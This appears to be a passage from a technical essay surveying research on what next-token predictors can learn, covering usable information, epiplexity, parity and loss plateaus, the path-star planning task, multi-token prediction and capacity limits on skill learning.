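### Information that a predictor can use

Shannon's information theory doesn't register any of this, because it measures what a predictor with unlimited computation could learn. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace that ideal predictor with a family V of permitted ones, such as all the networks of a certain size. For an outcome Y and a text X, they define

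H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that predictor f gives to y after reading x. The first quantity is the lowest average log-loss that the family can reach or approach with the text, and H_V(Y|∅) is the same without the text. Their difference is the usable information. Xu and colleagues also require that a predictor in V can always ignore the text, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, the definitions reduce to Shannon's.

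In the lemma example, a predictor that goes only by how often mathematicians cite each lemma has a loss of 5 nats. The proof so far determines the lemma, so it carries 5 nats of Shannon information about it. If the best predictor in V can narrow the choice to eight lemmas but no further, its loss is 2.08 nats, and the usable information is 2.92 nats. A larger family that includes a predictor able to do the derivation has a loss of zero. The residual gain is the 2.08-nat difference in loss between the two families, and a network limited to V can't achieve any of it.

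Computation can create usable information, although it can't create Shannon information. Xu and colleagues describe a message encrypted with RSA using a public key. The ciphertext and the plaintext determine each other, so they carry the same Shannon information about, say, the message's topic. But a language-processing program can use almost none of the ciphertext's information until someone decrypts it. Similarly, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation inside a network can contain an answer in a form too convoluted for the model reading it to use.

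These are averages, so reading the text can still make a single prediction worse. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a pointwise version, which compares the probability of the actual outcome with and without the text and can be negative. Suppose "monotone" has a base rate of 0.4, but a proof is worded like a typical use of dominated convergence, so a predictor that relies on wording lowers the probability to 0.2. If the author then writes "monotone", reading the text has increased the predictor's log loss by 0.69 nats. A predictor that checked the functions could have avoided this.

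### Separating structure from apparent randomness

Usable information measures how well a permitted predictor can do, but not how much it has to learn to do so. Finzi and colleagues measure both. They look for the program P that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data X, among programs that run within a time limit T:

P* = argmin {|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]}

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log 1/P*(X)]

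The logarithms have base 2, so both quantities are in bits. |P| is the length of the program, and X usually stands for an entire dataset. H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the loss that remains under the best program. S_T is the length of that program, called epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. Coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign even odds. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has low values of both. A secure generator's output looks like coin tosses on both measures, although the program that produced it is short and fast.

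On this definition, the best program solves a step only if doing so reduces the total loss by more bits than the extra code adds to the program. Suppose the code for choosing among the eight lemmas takes a million bits. Each use saves 3 bits (2.08 nats), so the best program includes this code only if the dataset contains more than about 333,000 such steps. With fewer steps, the best program hedges, and the 3 bits count as time-bounded entropy even though a program could choose the right lemma within the time limit. Time-bounded entropy also includes the author's unpredictable choices of wording, so a high value doesn't mean that more computation would help.

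Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate both quantities by training networks. The simpler method measures how far the loss on each new batch lies above the final model's loss, and adds up these gaps over training. The total is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. If the loss falls steadily from 5 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens and then stays there, the estimate is a million bits. The area is zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for simple data, because the loss falls at once.

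This method is a heuristic because it subtracts one upper bound from another. A more rigorous method, typically two to ten times slower, trains a student network on text sampled from a teacher and adds up the KL divergence between them at each step. The heuristic estimates were usually several times higher, but the two methods mostly ranked datasets in a similar order. In web text, chess games and small images, epiplexity was only a tiny fraction of the total information, with web text having the most.

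### Simple rules that networks can and can't predict

The clearest experiments use elementary cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 updates from its starting state. Under every rule, the input fully determines the answer, so the answer has zero entropy given the input.

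Under rule 15, the loss fell quickly to its minimum. This rule sets each cell to the opposite of its left neighbour, so 48 updates move the pattern 48 cells to the right. Under rule 30, the networks made no progress and predicted the outcome no better than they would a coin toss. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly.

An ordinary program can compute the Rule 30 answer with 48 passes along the row, or about 3,000 table look-ups. The largest networks in the experiment had nine layers. In a separate experiment with only 8 updates of the same rule, networks reached the lowest possible loss when predicting the later row from the earlier one. They didn't reach it when predicting the earlier row from the later one, which researchers believe to be a one-way problem.

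In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained some networks to predict the result of 64 updates of rule 54 directly, and gave others more serial steps by training them to write out intermediate rows first. Writing out every fourth row made the prediction much easier once the computing budget passed a threshold. The combined description length and epiplexity then dropped abruptly, probably because these networks had found the short solution of applying the rule repeatedly. Below the threshold, the networks that predicted the result directly did better. Writing out a row only every 8, 16 or 32 updates gave no advantage.

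The networks that couldn't apply the rule 64 times still improved, and their epiplexity rose with more computation. The researchers think these networks learned about the patterns that rule 54 produces, such as small shapes that travel along the row and collide in predictable ways. This is a plausible reading of the loss curves, but the researchers didn't look inside the networks to check.

### Learning more than the writer used

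Finzi and colleagues use these results to argue against the view that a model can learn nothing from data beyond the process that produced it. A short rule generates the patterns, but a predictor without time to run the rule may need a longer program that describes the patterns themselves. A model can also learn extra structure when the writer had information that the reader lacks. They quote Ilya Sutskever's example of a murder mystery, where a model that predicts the culprit's name must have worked it out from the clues. The writer may have picked the murderer first and so never had to deduce the name.

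They tested this with rule 30 by hiding the first h cells of a 32-cell row and training networks to predict the row after four updates. For h from 0 to 5, the loss fell to h bits, the lowest possible, but the training compute needed grew exponentially with h. This fits a strategy of working out the consequences of all 2^h possible rows and dropping those that the printed cells contradict. With three hidden cells, there are eight possible rows and the loss is 2.08 nats, and the networks did what the hedger with eight experts does. This required a more complex procedure than the one that generated the data, which only applied the rule four times to a complete row.

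A second test used random sequences of eight symbols, in which the current symbol sets the probabilities for the next. The networks were given these probabilities for some symbols and had to estimate the rest from the sequence. Their loss matched the theoretical value for a predictor that does both. Epiplexity was higher when they had to use given probabilities and estimate missing ones than when they were given all the probabilities or none. The process that produced the data did not involve this estimation.

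In both tests, the networks use the extra structure to hedge. No amount of computation reveals the hidden cells at the start of the row, and the networks learned to spread probability over the possibilities and update it well. These results support Yudkowsky's claim that prediction can require more than writing, but they don't show a network solving a step whose answer the text already determines.

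The chess experiment comes closer to Tom Shlomi's example of a record that names the winner first. Finzi and colleagues trained networks of 1 to 160 million parameters on games from the website Lichess, with the final board printed either before or after the moves. Putting the board first raised both the loss and the epiplexity, although the difference disappeared when the networks were trained with little compute. After further training of the 10-million-parameter versions on two new tasks, the board-first network was clearly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much, but about equal at solving chess puzzles. It had apparently learned more about positions, which is some evidence that printing the outcome first rewards understanding. Its higher loss shows that it was still hedging over many moves.

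Whether a predictor has to learn more than the generator contains thus depends on whether it can find a shortcut. Where computable regularities reveal part of the answer, as the travelling shapes of rule 54 do, lower loss requires learning them, which favours solving. A secure pseudorandom generator has no such regularities, so the best feasible predictor just assigns even odds and is even simpler than the generator. Finzi and colleagues conjecture that there is no general limit on how much larger the best predictor's program can be than the generator's, but they haven't proved it.

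### Rational bets on unproved statements

Standard probability theory forbids giving a probability of 1/8 to a lemma when the text already determines whether it works. If a mathematical statement is true, everything implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2, and a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfect reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of π as of 1 + 1 = 2.

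Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues propose a standard in *Logical Induction* (2016) for reasoners who haven't yet had time to work out the answer. They treat a probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The usual argument for the laws of probability is that a rational person's prices shouldn't let a bookmaker guarantee a profit. But a bookmaker can do that merely by knowing a mathematical fact that the person doesn't, as they explain in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). They therefore consider only traders with polynomial-time strategies. A reasoner meets their standard if no such trader can make unlimited profits from its prices over time while risking only a limited amount.

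Suppose a share in "this digit of π is a 7" pays a dollar if the claim is true, and the price stays at 5 cents for digit after digit. About one share in ten pays out, so a trader who buys one each time makes 5 cents a share on average, and her profits grow without limit. At 10 cents, she would need an efficient way to pick out the 7s, and nobody knows one for digits far enough out. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a reasoner meeting their standard will settle on about 10% until it can compute the digit. They also give an algorithm that meets the standard.

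So a reasoner can be right to hedge about a mathematical fact, but only after it has used every pattern it could detect with little computation. If a quick check shows that the space isn't compact, a trader can easily profit from a reasoner that still prices all eight lemmas at 12.5 cents.

We can infer little about language models from this guarantee. It holds in the limit, with no useful bound on how long the reasoner takes to get there, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. Their reasoner also gets more computing time with each passing day, while a network applies the same number of layers to every token. And no theorem shows that training by gradient descent produces such a reasoner, so a network's hedge may be well calibrated or badly wrong.

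### Three kinds of hard step

Hard steps with a determined answer fall into three groups by how much computation they take. Some are beyond any feasible predictor, such as recovering an unguessable text from its hash or the early digits of a large prime factor from the product. The loss from hedging on these steps can be hundreds of nats, but neither more training nor a larger network of any realistic size can reduce it.

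Other steps are easy for a computer but take more serial work than one forward pass allows. Computing the hash of a text is probably one. The hash function SHA-256 mixes each block of text in 64 rounds, and each round depends on the result of the one before. The nine-layer networks could not apply rule 30 to a row 48 times, apparently for the same reason. Finzi and colleagues note that cryptographers believe some functions look random specifically to circuits of limited depth. If the text goes straight to the answer of such a step, the network can only hedge. A deeper network might manage some of these steps, and the same network might too if the text included the working, because each line would then be a separate, shorter prediction.

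The remaining steps fit into one forward pass. Eight updates of rule 30 did, and checking whether a sequence of functions ever decreases may. The trained network can achieve the residual gain only on these steps. A step can also fall partly into this group. If one pass can narrow eight lemmas to two but not choose between them, the network can cut its loss from 2.08 nats to 0.69 and has to hedge between the two that remain.

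## Why gradient descent can stop at the hedge

Even when a hard step fits into one forward pass, training has to find weights that carry it out. A network usually learns a good hedge long before it can solve the step. Gradient descent then has to get from the hedge to the solution through small weight changes that each lower the loss a little, but at some hard steps almost no small change lowers it.

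### How the pushes cancel

Let z_i be the raw score that the network gives candidate i before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If candidate c is the one in the text, the log-loss and its derivative with respect to each score are

L = ln Σ e^(z_j) − z_c

∂L/∂z_i = p_i − y_i

Here p_i is the network's probability for candidate i, and y_i is 1 for the candidate in the text and 0 for the others. Gradient descent moves each score against its derivative. If the network hedges evenly over eight lemmas, giving each a probability of 0.125, the right lemma's score gets an upward push of 0.875 and each of the other seven gets a downward push of 0.125. If the network puts 95% on the right lemma, the upward push is only 0.05. So in any single proof, the push towards the right answer is much stronger for a network that hedges than for one that solves the step.

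But training can't adjust the scores of one proof separately, because it adjusts weights that the network uses for every text. Suppose the network computes a feature that is 1 for 400 out of 800 proofs and 0 for the rest, and one weight connects this feature to the score of lemma A. If lemma A is right in an eighth of those 400 proofs, the pushes on the weight add up to 50 × 0.875 − 350 × 0.125, which is zero. If lemma A is right in a fifth of them, the sum is 80 × 0.875 − 320 × 0.125, or 30, and the weight grows.

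At a calibrated hedge, the average push on this weight equals the covariance between the feature and lemma A being right. Weights in earlier layers affect the feature, and the pushes on them also average to zero unless changing them slightly would make the feature covary with the answer. Gradient descent can therefore improve on the hedge only if the network already computes something correlated with the answer, or would after a small change. A compactness check that rules out four lemmas meets this condition, but a derivation whose intermediate results carry no information about the answer until the last step does not.

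The cancellation holds only on average. Each batch leaves a random remainder, which moves the weights in no consistent direction. If training repeats the same proofs many times, the network can lower its loss by memorising which lemma belongs to which proof, but that doesn't help it with new proofs.

### Parity

Parity is the standard example of a problem with no reward for partial progress. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) gave networks random strings of n bits. The label depends on whether the number of ones among k of those bits is odd or even, and the network has to find out which k bits count. If three of 50 bits count, there are 19,600 possible triples.

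A network that has found two of the three bits can't predict any better than one that has found none. The parity of the two bits matches the label only half the time, because the third bit is as likely to be 1 as 0. The best prediction stays at even odds, with a loss of 0.693 nats, until the network uses all three bits. In the lemma example, partial progress does lower the loss, because each condition the network checks rules out some candidates.

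Each example rules out about half of the wrong triples, so twenty examples are usually enough to identify the right one. But a method that learns only from noisy averages over examples, as gradient descent roughly does, needs on the order of n^k steps to find k relevant bits among n. Doubling k therefore squares the number of steps.

Barak and colleagues found that networks can nevertheless learn small cases. They tested strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits with two to four relevant bits. Given a suitable learning rate, a wide range of network designs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of runs. In most designs, the error barely changed for a long time and then fell quickly.

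The networks weren't just searching at random. Random search would have made some runs succeed very early, and none did. The time a run took also depended mainly on the network's initial weights, not on which examples it saw. The pushes don't cancel completely because a neuron with random weights responds to a weighted sum of all the bits, rather than testing one set at a time. This response correlates very slightly with many parities at once, including the right one. Gradient descent gradually amplifies this correlation while the loss stays almost flat. The researchers proved that, for an idealised design, the error stays at 49% or more for nearly all of the time before the network succeeds.

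Training doesn't necessarily stop at the hedge, even for parity, but the correlation that leads away from it becomes too weak to use as the number of relevant bits grows. If 25 of 50 bits are relevant, there are more than 10^14 possible sets of relevant bits.

### What happens on a loss plateau

More recent experiments show what a network learns while its loss is flat. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 numbers, each from 1 to 16, copy the first, and then give the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. The sums resemble parity because knowing one number in a pair rules out only one of the 17 possible results.

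The network soon copied the first number correctly but kept failing on the sums. On several other tasks, including multi-digit addition, Gopalani and Hu also found that networks learned the easy tokens of an answer early while the loss on the other tokens stayed high. During the plateau, the network also tended to output the same number repeatedly, and its internal representations of different positions became nearly identical.

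Meanwhile, the network was making progress on attention, which lets a layer read what the layer below computed at earlier positions. The share of attention that went to the right pair of numbers rose before the loss fell. When the researchers multiplied the attention to these positions by ten during training, the network learned the task sooner. When they multiplied it by 0.2 or 0.5, the plateau lasted longer. A network that started with the final attention weights had no significant plateau, but starting with the final weights of the other layers didn't help.

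So we can't tell from a flat loss at the hedge whether a network will soon find the solution or never will. Gopalani and Hu also saw the repetition and the nearly identical representations early in the training of two language models, Pythia and OLMo. That suggests that large models go through a similar phase, but not that any particular skill is about to appear.

### The path-star task

In both experiments, the network has to combine several inputs before it gets any reward. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task in which the training text itself makes this harder. Their path-star graph has a central start node with several arms, each a chain of nodes. The network receives the graph, the start node and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write out the path from the start to the goal.

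The nodes have random number labels, and the input lists the graph's edges in random order, each with the node nearer the start first. Suppose a graph has two arms, 7–3–9–12 and 7–5–1–8, and the goal is 12. The input could be

5 1 | 3 9 | 7 5 | 9 12 | 1 8 | 7 3 / 7 12 =

and the correct continuation is 7 3 9 12. The only hard choice is whether to go from 7 to 3 or to 5. Working backwards makes it easy. The edge that ends in 12 starts at 9, the edge that ends in 9 starts at 3, and 3 is next to the start. Each step is a lookup in the list.

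Teacher forcing gives the network an easier way to predict the nodes after the first choice. Once "7 3" is in the input, the network can find the edge that starts with 3 and copy the 9, then find the edge that starts with 9 and copy the 12, all without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

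The shortcut also removes most of the training signal. When the network predicts the later nodes with near certainty, the difference between p and y is close to zero at those tokens, so they barely change the weights. The network can then learn the backward route only from the loss at the first node, and only the complete route lowers the loss there. With ten possible operations at each of four steps, there are 10,000 combinations, and a single wrong operation leads to an arbitrary node. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue, without a formal proof, that the search therefore takes time exponential in the number of steps. They note that it would be much shorter if the network tended to repeat the same operation, since there would then be only ten options to try.

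The researchers trained three networks on 200,000 graphs at a time: a small transformer that started from random weights; GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI had already trained on web text; and Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention. On new graphs of the same shape, all three got about 49% of paths right with two arms, 19–20% with five and 8–10% with ten, roughly what they would get by picking an arm at random. When the researchers gave the networks a randomly chosen first node, they followed that arm to its end in 96–100% of cases, whether or not it led to the goal.

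The networks had perfect accuracy on the training graphs. According to *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), this is because they memorise the first node during training, and on a new graph they pick a random neighbour of the start. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, prevented memorisation by generating new graphs throughout training. Networks that failed in this setting hedged evenly, giving all the possible first nodes equal probability.

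### How much of the loss the shortcut removes

*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the task with 50 labels, five arms and five nodes on each path. The input gives the start and the goal, so three nodes are left to predict. A predictor that assigns equal probability to all 50 labels has a loss of 3 × ln 50, or 11.7 nats. A predictor that hedges over the five arms and then uses the shortcut has a loss of ln 5, or 1.61 nats, which is 86% lower and requires no planning.

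Hedging removes an even larger share of the loss when paths are longer. With six nodes on each path, the predictor with no information loses 15.6 nats and the hedger still loses 1.61, so hedging removes 90%. With two arms and 20 nodes per path, it removes 99%. The remaining gain from planning doesn't shrink as the path gets longer, but the network has to find a longer backward route.

### A hardness proof

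Hu and colleagues prove that once a network has learned the shortcut perfectly, the remaining task is at least as hard as parity. In the proof, they turn a string of bits into a graph with two arms. The nodes are numbered from −n to n, and the start node, 0, connects to 1 and −1. If bit i is 0, the arms continue straight, so node i connects to i + 1 and −i connects to −(i + 1). If bit i is 1, the arms swap sides, so node i connects to −(i + 1) and −i connects to i + 1.

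The arm that leads to the goal, node n, starts at 1 if the number of swaps is even and at −1 if it is odd. With the bits 1, 0, 1, for example, the path goes from 0 to 1, −2, −3 and 4. Predicting the first node is therefore the same as working out whether the number of ones is even or odd.

This proof covers specially constructed graphs, not the random ones in the experiments. It also depends on parity being hard to learn by gradient descent, even though an ordinary program can compute it by counting the ones. Much experimental evidence supports this, but it is only a conjecture that the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of bits. Hu and colleagues point out that transformers can represent a solution to the path-star task, and therefore attribute the failure to optimisation.

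An experiment by Bachmann and Nagarajan supports this view. They removed the rest of the path and trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node. It still scored about 50% with two arms and 19% with five. So the first node is hard to learn by itself, even without the shortcut, and the shortcut takes away the help that the later nodes could have provided.

### Training on more than the next token

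Bachmann and Nagarajan tried two ways to restore that help. In teacherless training, they replaced the true path in the input with copies of a dummy token, so the network had to predict every node from the graph alone. The node just before the goal is then the easiest to find, and each node the network finds makes the one before it easier. GPT-2 Large learned the later nodes sooner. In the second method, they reversed the path, so the network wrote the goal first and worked back to the start.

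The table shows the percentage of complete paths that each network got right on new graphs.

| Training | Network | 2 arms, 5 nodes | 2 arms, 20 nodes | 5 arms, 5 nodes | 10 arms, 5 nodes | 20 arms, 5 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Small transformer | 49.8 | 49.1 | 19.1 | 8.1 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary | GPT-2 Large | 48.9 | 49.2 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Ordinary | Mamba | 48.5 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 9.3 | 0.0 |
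| Teacherless | Small transformer | 99.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Teacherless | GPT-2 Large | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| Teacherless | Mamba | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Reversed | Small transformer | 99.7 | 99.8 | 100 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| Reversed | GPT-2 Large | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Reversed | Mamba | 98.5 | 96.2 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 0.0 |

Reversal worked in almost every case, but someone has to know which order is easier. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite evidence that reversing natural-language text makes predictions worse. Teacherless training doesn't require this knowledge, but in most cases it was so hard that the networks couldn't fit even the training graphs.

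Multi-token prediction is a milder change. The network still sees the true preceding text, but additional output layers predict tokens further ahead. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used these layers only during training, and the network afterwards wrote one token at a time as usual. With 500,000 training examples on graphs with two arms and five-node paths, predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100%.

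Their explanation comes from a simplified two-layer transformer and a path with one node between the start and the goal. Under ordinary training, the first layer's attention to the goal lowers the loss only if the second layer already uses it to find the middle node, and at first it doesn't. The extra output has to predict the goal and reads directly from the first layer, so it trains that layer to attend to the goal whatever the second layer is doing. The second layer then only has to find the edge that ends at the goal. Huang and colleagues found similar attention patterns in an eight-layer transformer on graphs with five arms.

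The method's benefit depends heavily on the problem. In one test, the network had to assign true or false to each variable to make a logical formula true. Accuracy rose from 10.4% with ordinary training to 87.5% when the network predicted seven tokens at once. In Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

Hu and colleagues introduced the belief state transformer, which has one encoder for the beginning of a text and another for the end. It learns to predict both the token that follows the beginning and the token that precedes the end. To generate text, it uses an empty ending. It solved all three kinds of graph they tried, including graphs with two arms and 20-node paths, on which teacherless training failed.

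These objectives can slow training and worsen log-loss, even in a network that scores better on these planning tasks. On a set of children's stories, the original belief state transformer trained about 15 times more slowly than an ordinary transformer, and its next-token loss was 1.01 instead of 0.93. A revised version matched the ordinary transformer's loss while training at about a quarter of its speed, but the path-star results come from the original version. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also found that the extra predictions in belief-state, multi-token and joint-prediction models made next-token prediction significantly worse.

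### Missing incentives and missed solutions

Hu and colleagues also identify cases where log-loss gives no incentive to plan. Suppose half of all texts are ACA and the other half BCB. The second letter is always C, so the network can predict it without preparing for the third. It can then predict the third letter by looking back at the first, and its total loss will be as low as possible.

Multi-token prediction doesn't always create this incentive either. Suppose the possible texts are DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, all equally common. The last two letters match after D and differ after S, but in both cases each letter on its own is equally likely to be A or B. A network that predicts the two letters with separate outputs can therefore reach the lowest possible loss without distinguishing D from S at that point.

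*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) describes a less clear-cut case. A network has to write the names of two siblings followed by their parent. The natural method is to choose the parent first, but a network can also learn which siblings go together and add the parent at the end. Both methods can give equally good probabilities, so a perfect predictor could use either. But the second requires more learning. With ten parents who have 20 children each, the first method requires learning 200 parent–child pairs, while the second requires learning 3,800 ordered pairs of siblings.

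At the first node of a path-star graph with five arms, a network that plans would have a loss 1.61 nats lower on every example than one that hedges evenly across the arms. The teacherless version of GPT-2 Large finds the right path 99% of the time, so a network of this design can solve the task. Ordinary training therefore misses a solution that would lower its own loss. Christiano's encrypted game is different because no feasible network can obtain the large reward.

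### Easier versions of the same problem

One objection is that the path-star task removes most of what would let a network learn a hard step gradually. In the original experiments, every graph in a training set has the same shape, and the labels have no meaning. Mathematical writing, by contrast, includes one-line arguments as well as long ones, and its wording often contains clues to the method. A network could first learn to apply a theorem in cases that depend on one condition, then build on that skill in cases that depend on two or three.

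Parity becomes easier to learn when the bits are less evenly split between 0 and 1. Suppose that three bits count, as before, but each bit is 1 only a quarter of the time. The label is then odd about 44% of the time. This rises to 62.5% when a given relevant bit is 1 and falls to 37.5% when it is 0, while the irrelevant bits make no difference. The network can therefore detect each relevant bit separately, because the pushes no longer cancel.

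Frydenlund tested the objection on the path-star task. In one experiment, the input named a random node on the arm as the target instead of always naming the last one. The network only has to copy a target that is next to the start. A target one node further along requires a single backward lookup, and targets still further away require a few more. Small transformers trained this way learned to find the full path on small graphs, although the shortcut was still available for the later nodes. Mixing arms of different lengths also worked, as did hiding some of the true path during training. Frydenlund concludes that the task is hard mainly because it has no easier subproblems, and that more complex tasks are unlikely to have this problem to the same degree.

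Results on the binary trees that Huang and colleagues tested support the same conclusion. These trees branch at every node, so the network has to choose at each step and can't just copy the next edge. Choices close to the goal need little lookahead, and earlier ones need more. Networks trained with ordinary next-token prediction, which had stayed at 50% on the two-armed graphs, began to learn on the trees and did better with more data and larger sizes. Multi-token prediction still did better in most settings.

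Hints about the plan in the training text also help. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) inserted a later node of the path into the training examples as a subgoal, and models trained with ordinary teacher forcing could then solve longer graphs. Writers often give similar hints when they announce what they are about to prove.

But easier examples don't guarantee success. Hu and colleagues also replaced the goal with intermediate nodes, and their networks still failed. When Frydenlund repeated this with the original fixed set of training graphs, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded, so the result depends on details that have little to do with planning. Training on trees with a single valid order of nodes helped, but training on trees with several equally good branches mostly didn't. Frydenlund suspects that training on the branching trees teaches the network to spread its probability evenly, a habit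 it has to unlearn. If so, ordinary text could have a similar effect, because it has many points where several continuations are equally good.

All of Frydenlund's methods also became less reliable as the arms grew longer or more numerous. GPT-2 Large, though pretrained on web text, did no better than chance under ordinary training. Neither side has tested its claim on the kind of writing it is meant to explain. Bachmann and Nagarajan speculate that a network trained on novels would invent conflicts without planning their resolution, but they admit that this is hard to test and that their result may not carry over to ordinary text. Frydenlund's evidence against them comes from small networks and random graphs.

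## How a small gain competes for the network's capacity

Even when gradient descent could find weights that solve a hard step, those weights take up room the network could use for something else. A network has a fixed number of parameters, and training lasts a limited number of updates. A skill that takes several serial steps also needs room in several successive layers. To compare two uses of this capacity, we can multiply the nats of loss each saves per occurrence by how often it occurs, then divide by the capacity it needs.

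Suppose a network can learn that authors who use contractions early in a text tend to keep using them. This lowers the loss by 0.05 nats at one token in 100, so it lowers the average loss by 0.0005 nats per token. Choosing the right lemma out of eight lowers the loss by 2.08 nats. If such a step turns up once in 100,000 tokens, solving it lowers the average by 0.00002 nats per token, about a 24th as much. Learning to choose the lemma would be the better use of capacity only if it took less than a 24th as much capacity, or if such steps turned up more often than once in 4,160 tokens.

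This is a stricter test than the one Finzi and colleagues use. Under their test, a million-bit program for choosing the lemma is worth learning once it has saved a million bits, which takes about 333,000 uses. A trillion tokens would contain 10 million such steps, so the program would pass. But a network of fixed size may not have room for every program that passes, so even ideal training can leave out skills that would lower the loss.

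### Learning skills in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) used this kind of competition in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* to explain why loss falls smoothly as networks grow. They assume a network's abilities consist of separate units, called quanta, such as a fact or an algorithm. The network has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and ideal training adds the most useful ones first. If all quanta take the same capacity and reduce loss by the same amount per use, the order depends only on how often each one is used.

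Suppose the k-th most common quantum is useful at a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1). A network with room for n quanta misses all the others, so its extra loss is proportional to

Σ_{k>n} k^−(α+1) ≈ n^−α / α

If each quantum takes C parameters, a network with N parameters can hold N/C quanta, and its extra loss falls as N^−α. Michaud and colleagues measured an α of 0.083 for six of the Pythia language models. With that exponent, halving the extra loss takes more than 4,000 times as many quanta.

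They first tested the idea on 500 parity problems, with some much more common in training than others. Each input specified one problem, and the answer depended on 3 of 100 bits. The networks learned the problems roughly in order of frequency. The loss on each problem dropped abruptly, but the average over all problems fell smoothly because the drops came at different times.

Real text fitted the hypothesis less neatly. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, but for most it improved at several sizes, which they attribute to several quanta each helping a little. This explanation matches the lemma example, where each check rules out some candidates. It also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because some combination of quanta could produce almost any gradual curve.

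Later work kept the idea of discrete skills but revised when and in what order networks learn them. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps. The model assumes that a skill half as common takes twice as long to learn. In the alternative Domino model, loss falls equally fast with training steps and with parameters, which seems closer to published results. If the Domino model is more accurate, networks learn rare skills sooner than the skills' frequency alone suggests.

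In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) dropped the assumption that all skills are equally hard to learn and proposed that training favours the skill with the highest ratio of demand to conditional complexity. Demand is the share of examples that need the skill, and conditional complexity is how hard the skill is to learn given what the network can already do. For example, computing x⁸ may be much easier to learn if the network first learns squaring, which it can then apply three times. Among 64 equally difficult parity problems, the more common ones tended to be learned first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time.

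### A network that skips a source

A model can improve gradually on average and still learn nothing from one kind of text, without the average showing it. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) invented hundreds of thousands of people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They wrote these facts out in varied sentences, mixed the biographies into ordinary web text and trained Pythia models on the mixture. They credited a model with knowing a fact if it correctly completed a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

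The table shows the results for a model with 70 million parameters and 320,000 biographies. Random guessing would get about 0.4% of the facts right.

| Biographies' share of training text | Facts completed correctly |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Longer training barely helped below the threshold. With biographies making up 20% of the training data, Gu and colleagues extended training to 512 billion tokens, so that each biography appeared about 3,000 times. The model's accuracy on them stayed near zero.

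They compare the network to someone packing a knapsack, who picks the items with the most value for their size. A fact with an entropy of 10 bits takes 10 bits to store and saves 10 bits each time it comes up, so its value per unit of capacity is its frequency. The network could instead use that capacity for web text, where each extra unit brings a smaller gain as the network grows. An ideal network stores none of the biographies until that gain falls to the frequency of a single fact. Since all the facts are equally common, they become worth storing at the same point.

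If the loss on web text falls as M^−α, where M is the network's capacity, the gain from one more unit of capacity falls as M^−(α+1). The minimum frequency at which a fact is worth learning should therefore fall at the same rate. The quantization model gives the same formula for the frequency of the rarest quantum that a network has room for. Gu and colleagues predicted an exponent of 1.28 from the loss on web text, and measured 1.15 in an experiment where some biographies were more common than others.

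Each individual fact was rare in the failed runs, even though biographies made up a fifth of the text. A 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million biographies at that share got 0.4% of the facts right. When Gu and colleagues removed half of the biographies and showed the model the rest twice as often, accuracy rose to 37.5%.

### From facts to procedures

Gu and colleagues also tested two simple procedures. In one test, they replaced every page containing the word "slope" in a collection of mathematical web pages with demonstrations of calculating the slope between two points. They saw the same sudden jumps as the model or the share of mathematical text grew. In a typical run, the model solved 60% of new problems after seeing less than 5% of the possible ones, so it was not relying on memory alone. In the other test, a 70-million-parameter model learned to find the largest of 30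 numbers with 60% accuracy from fewer than 3,500 different examples.

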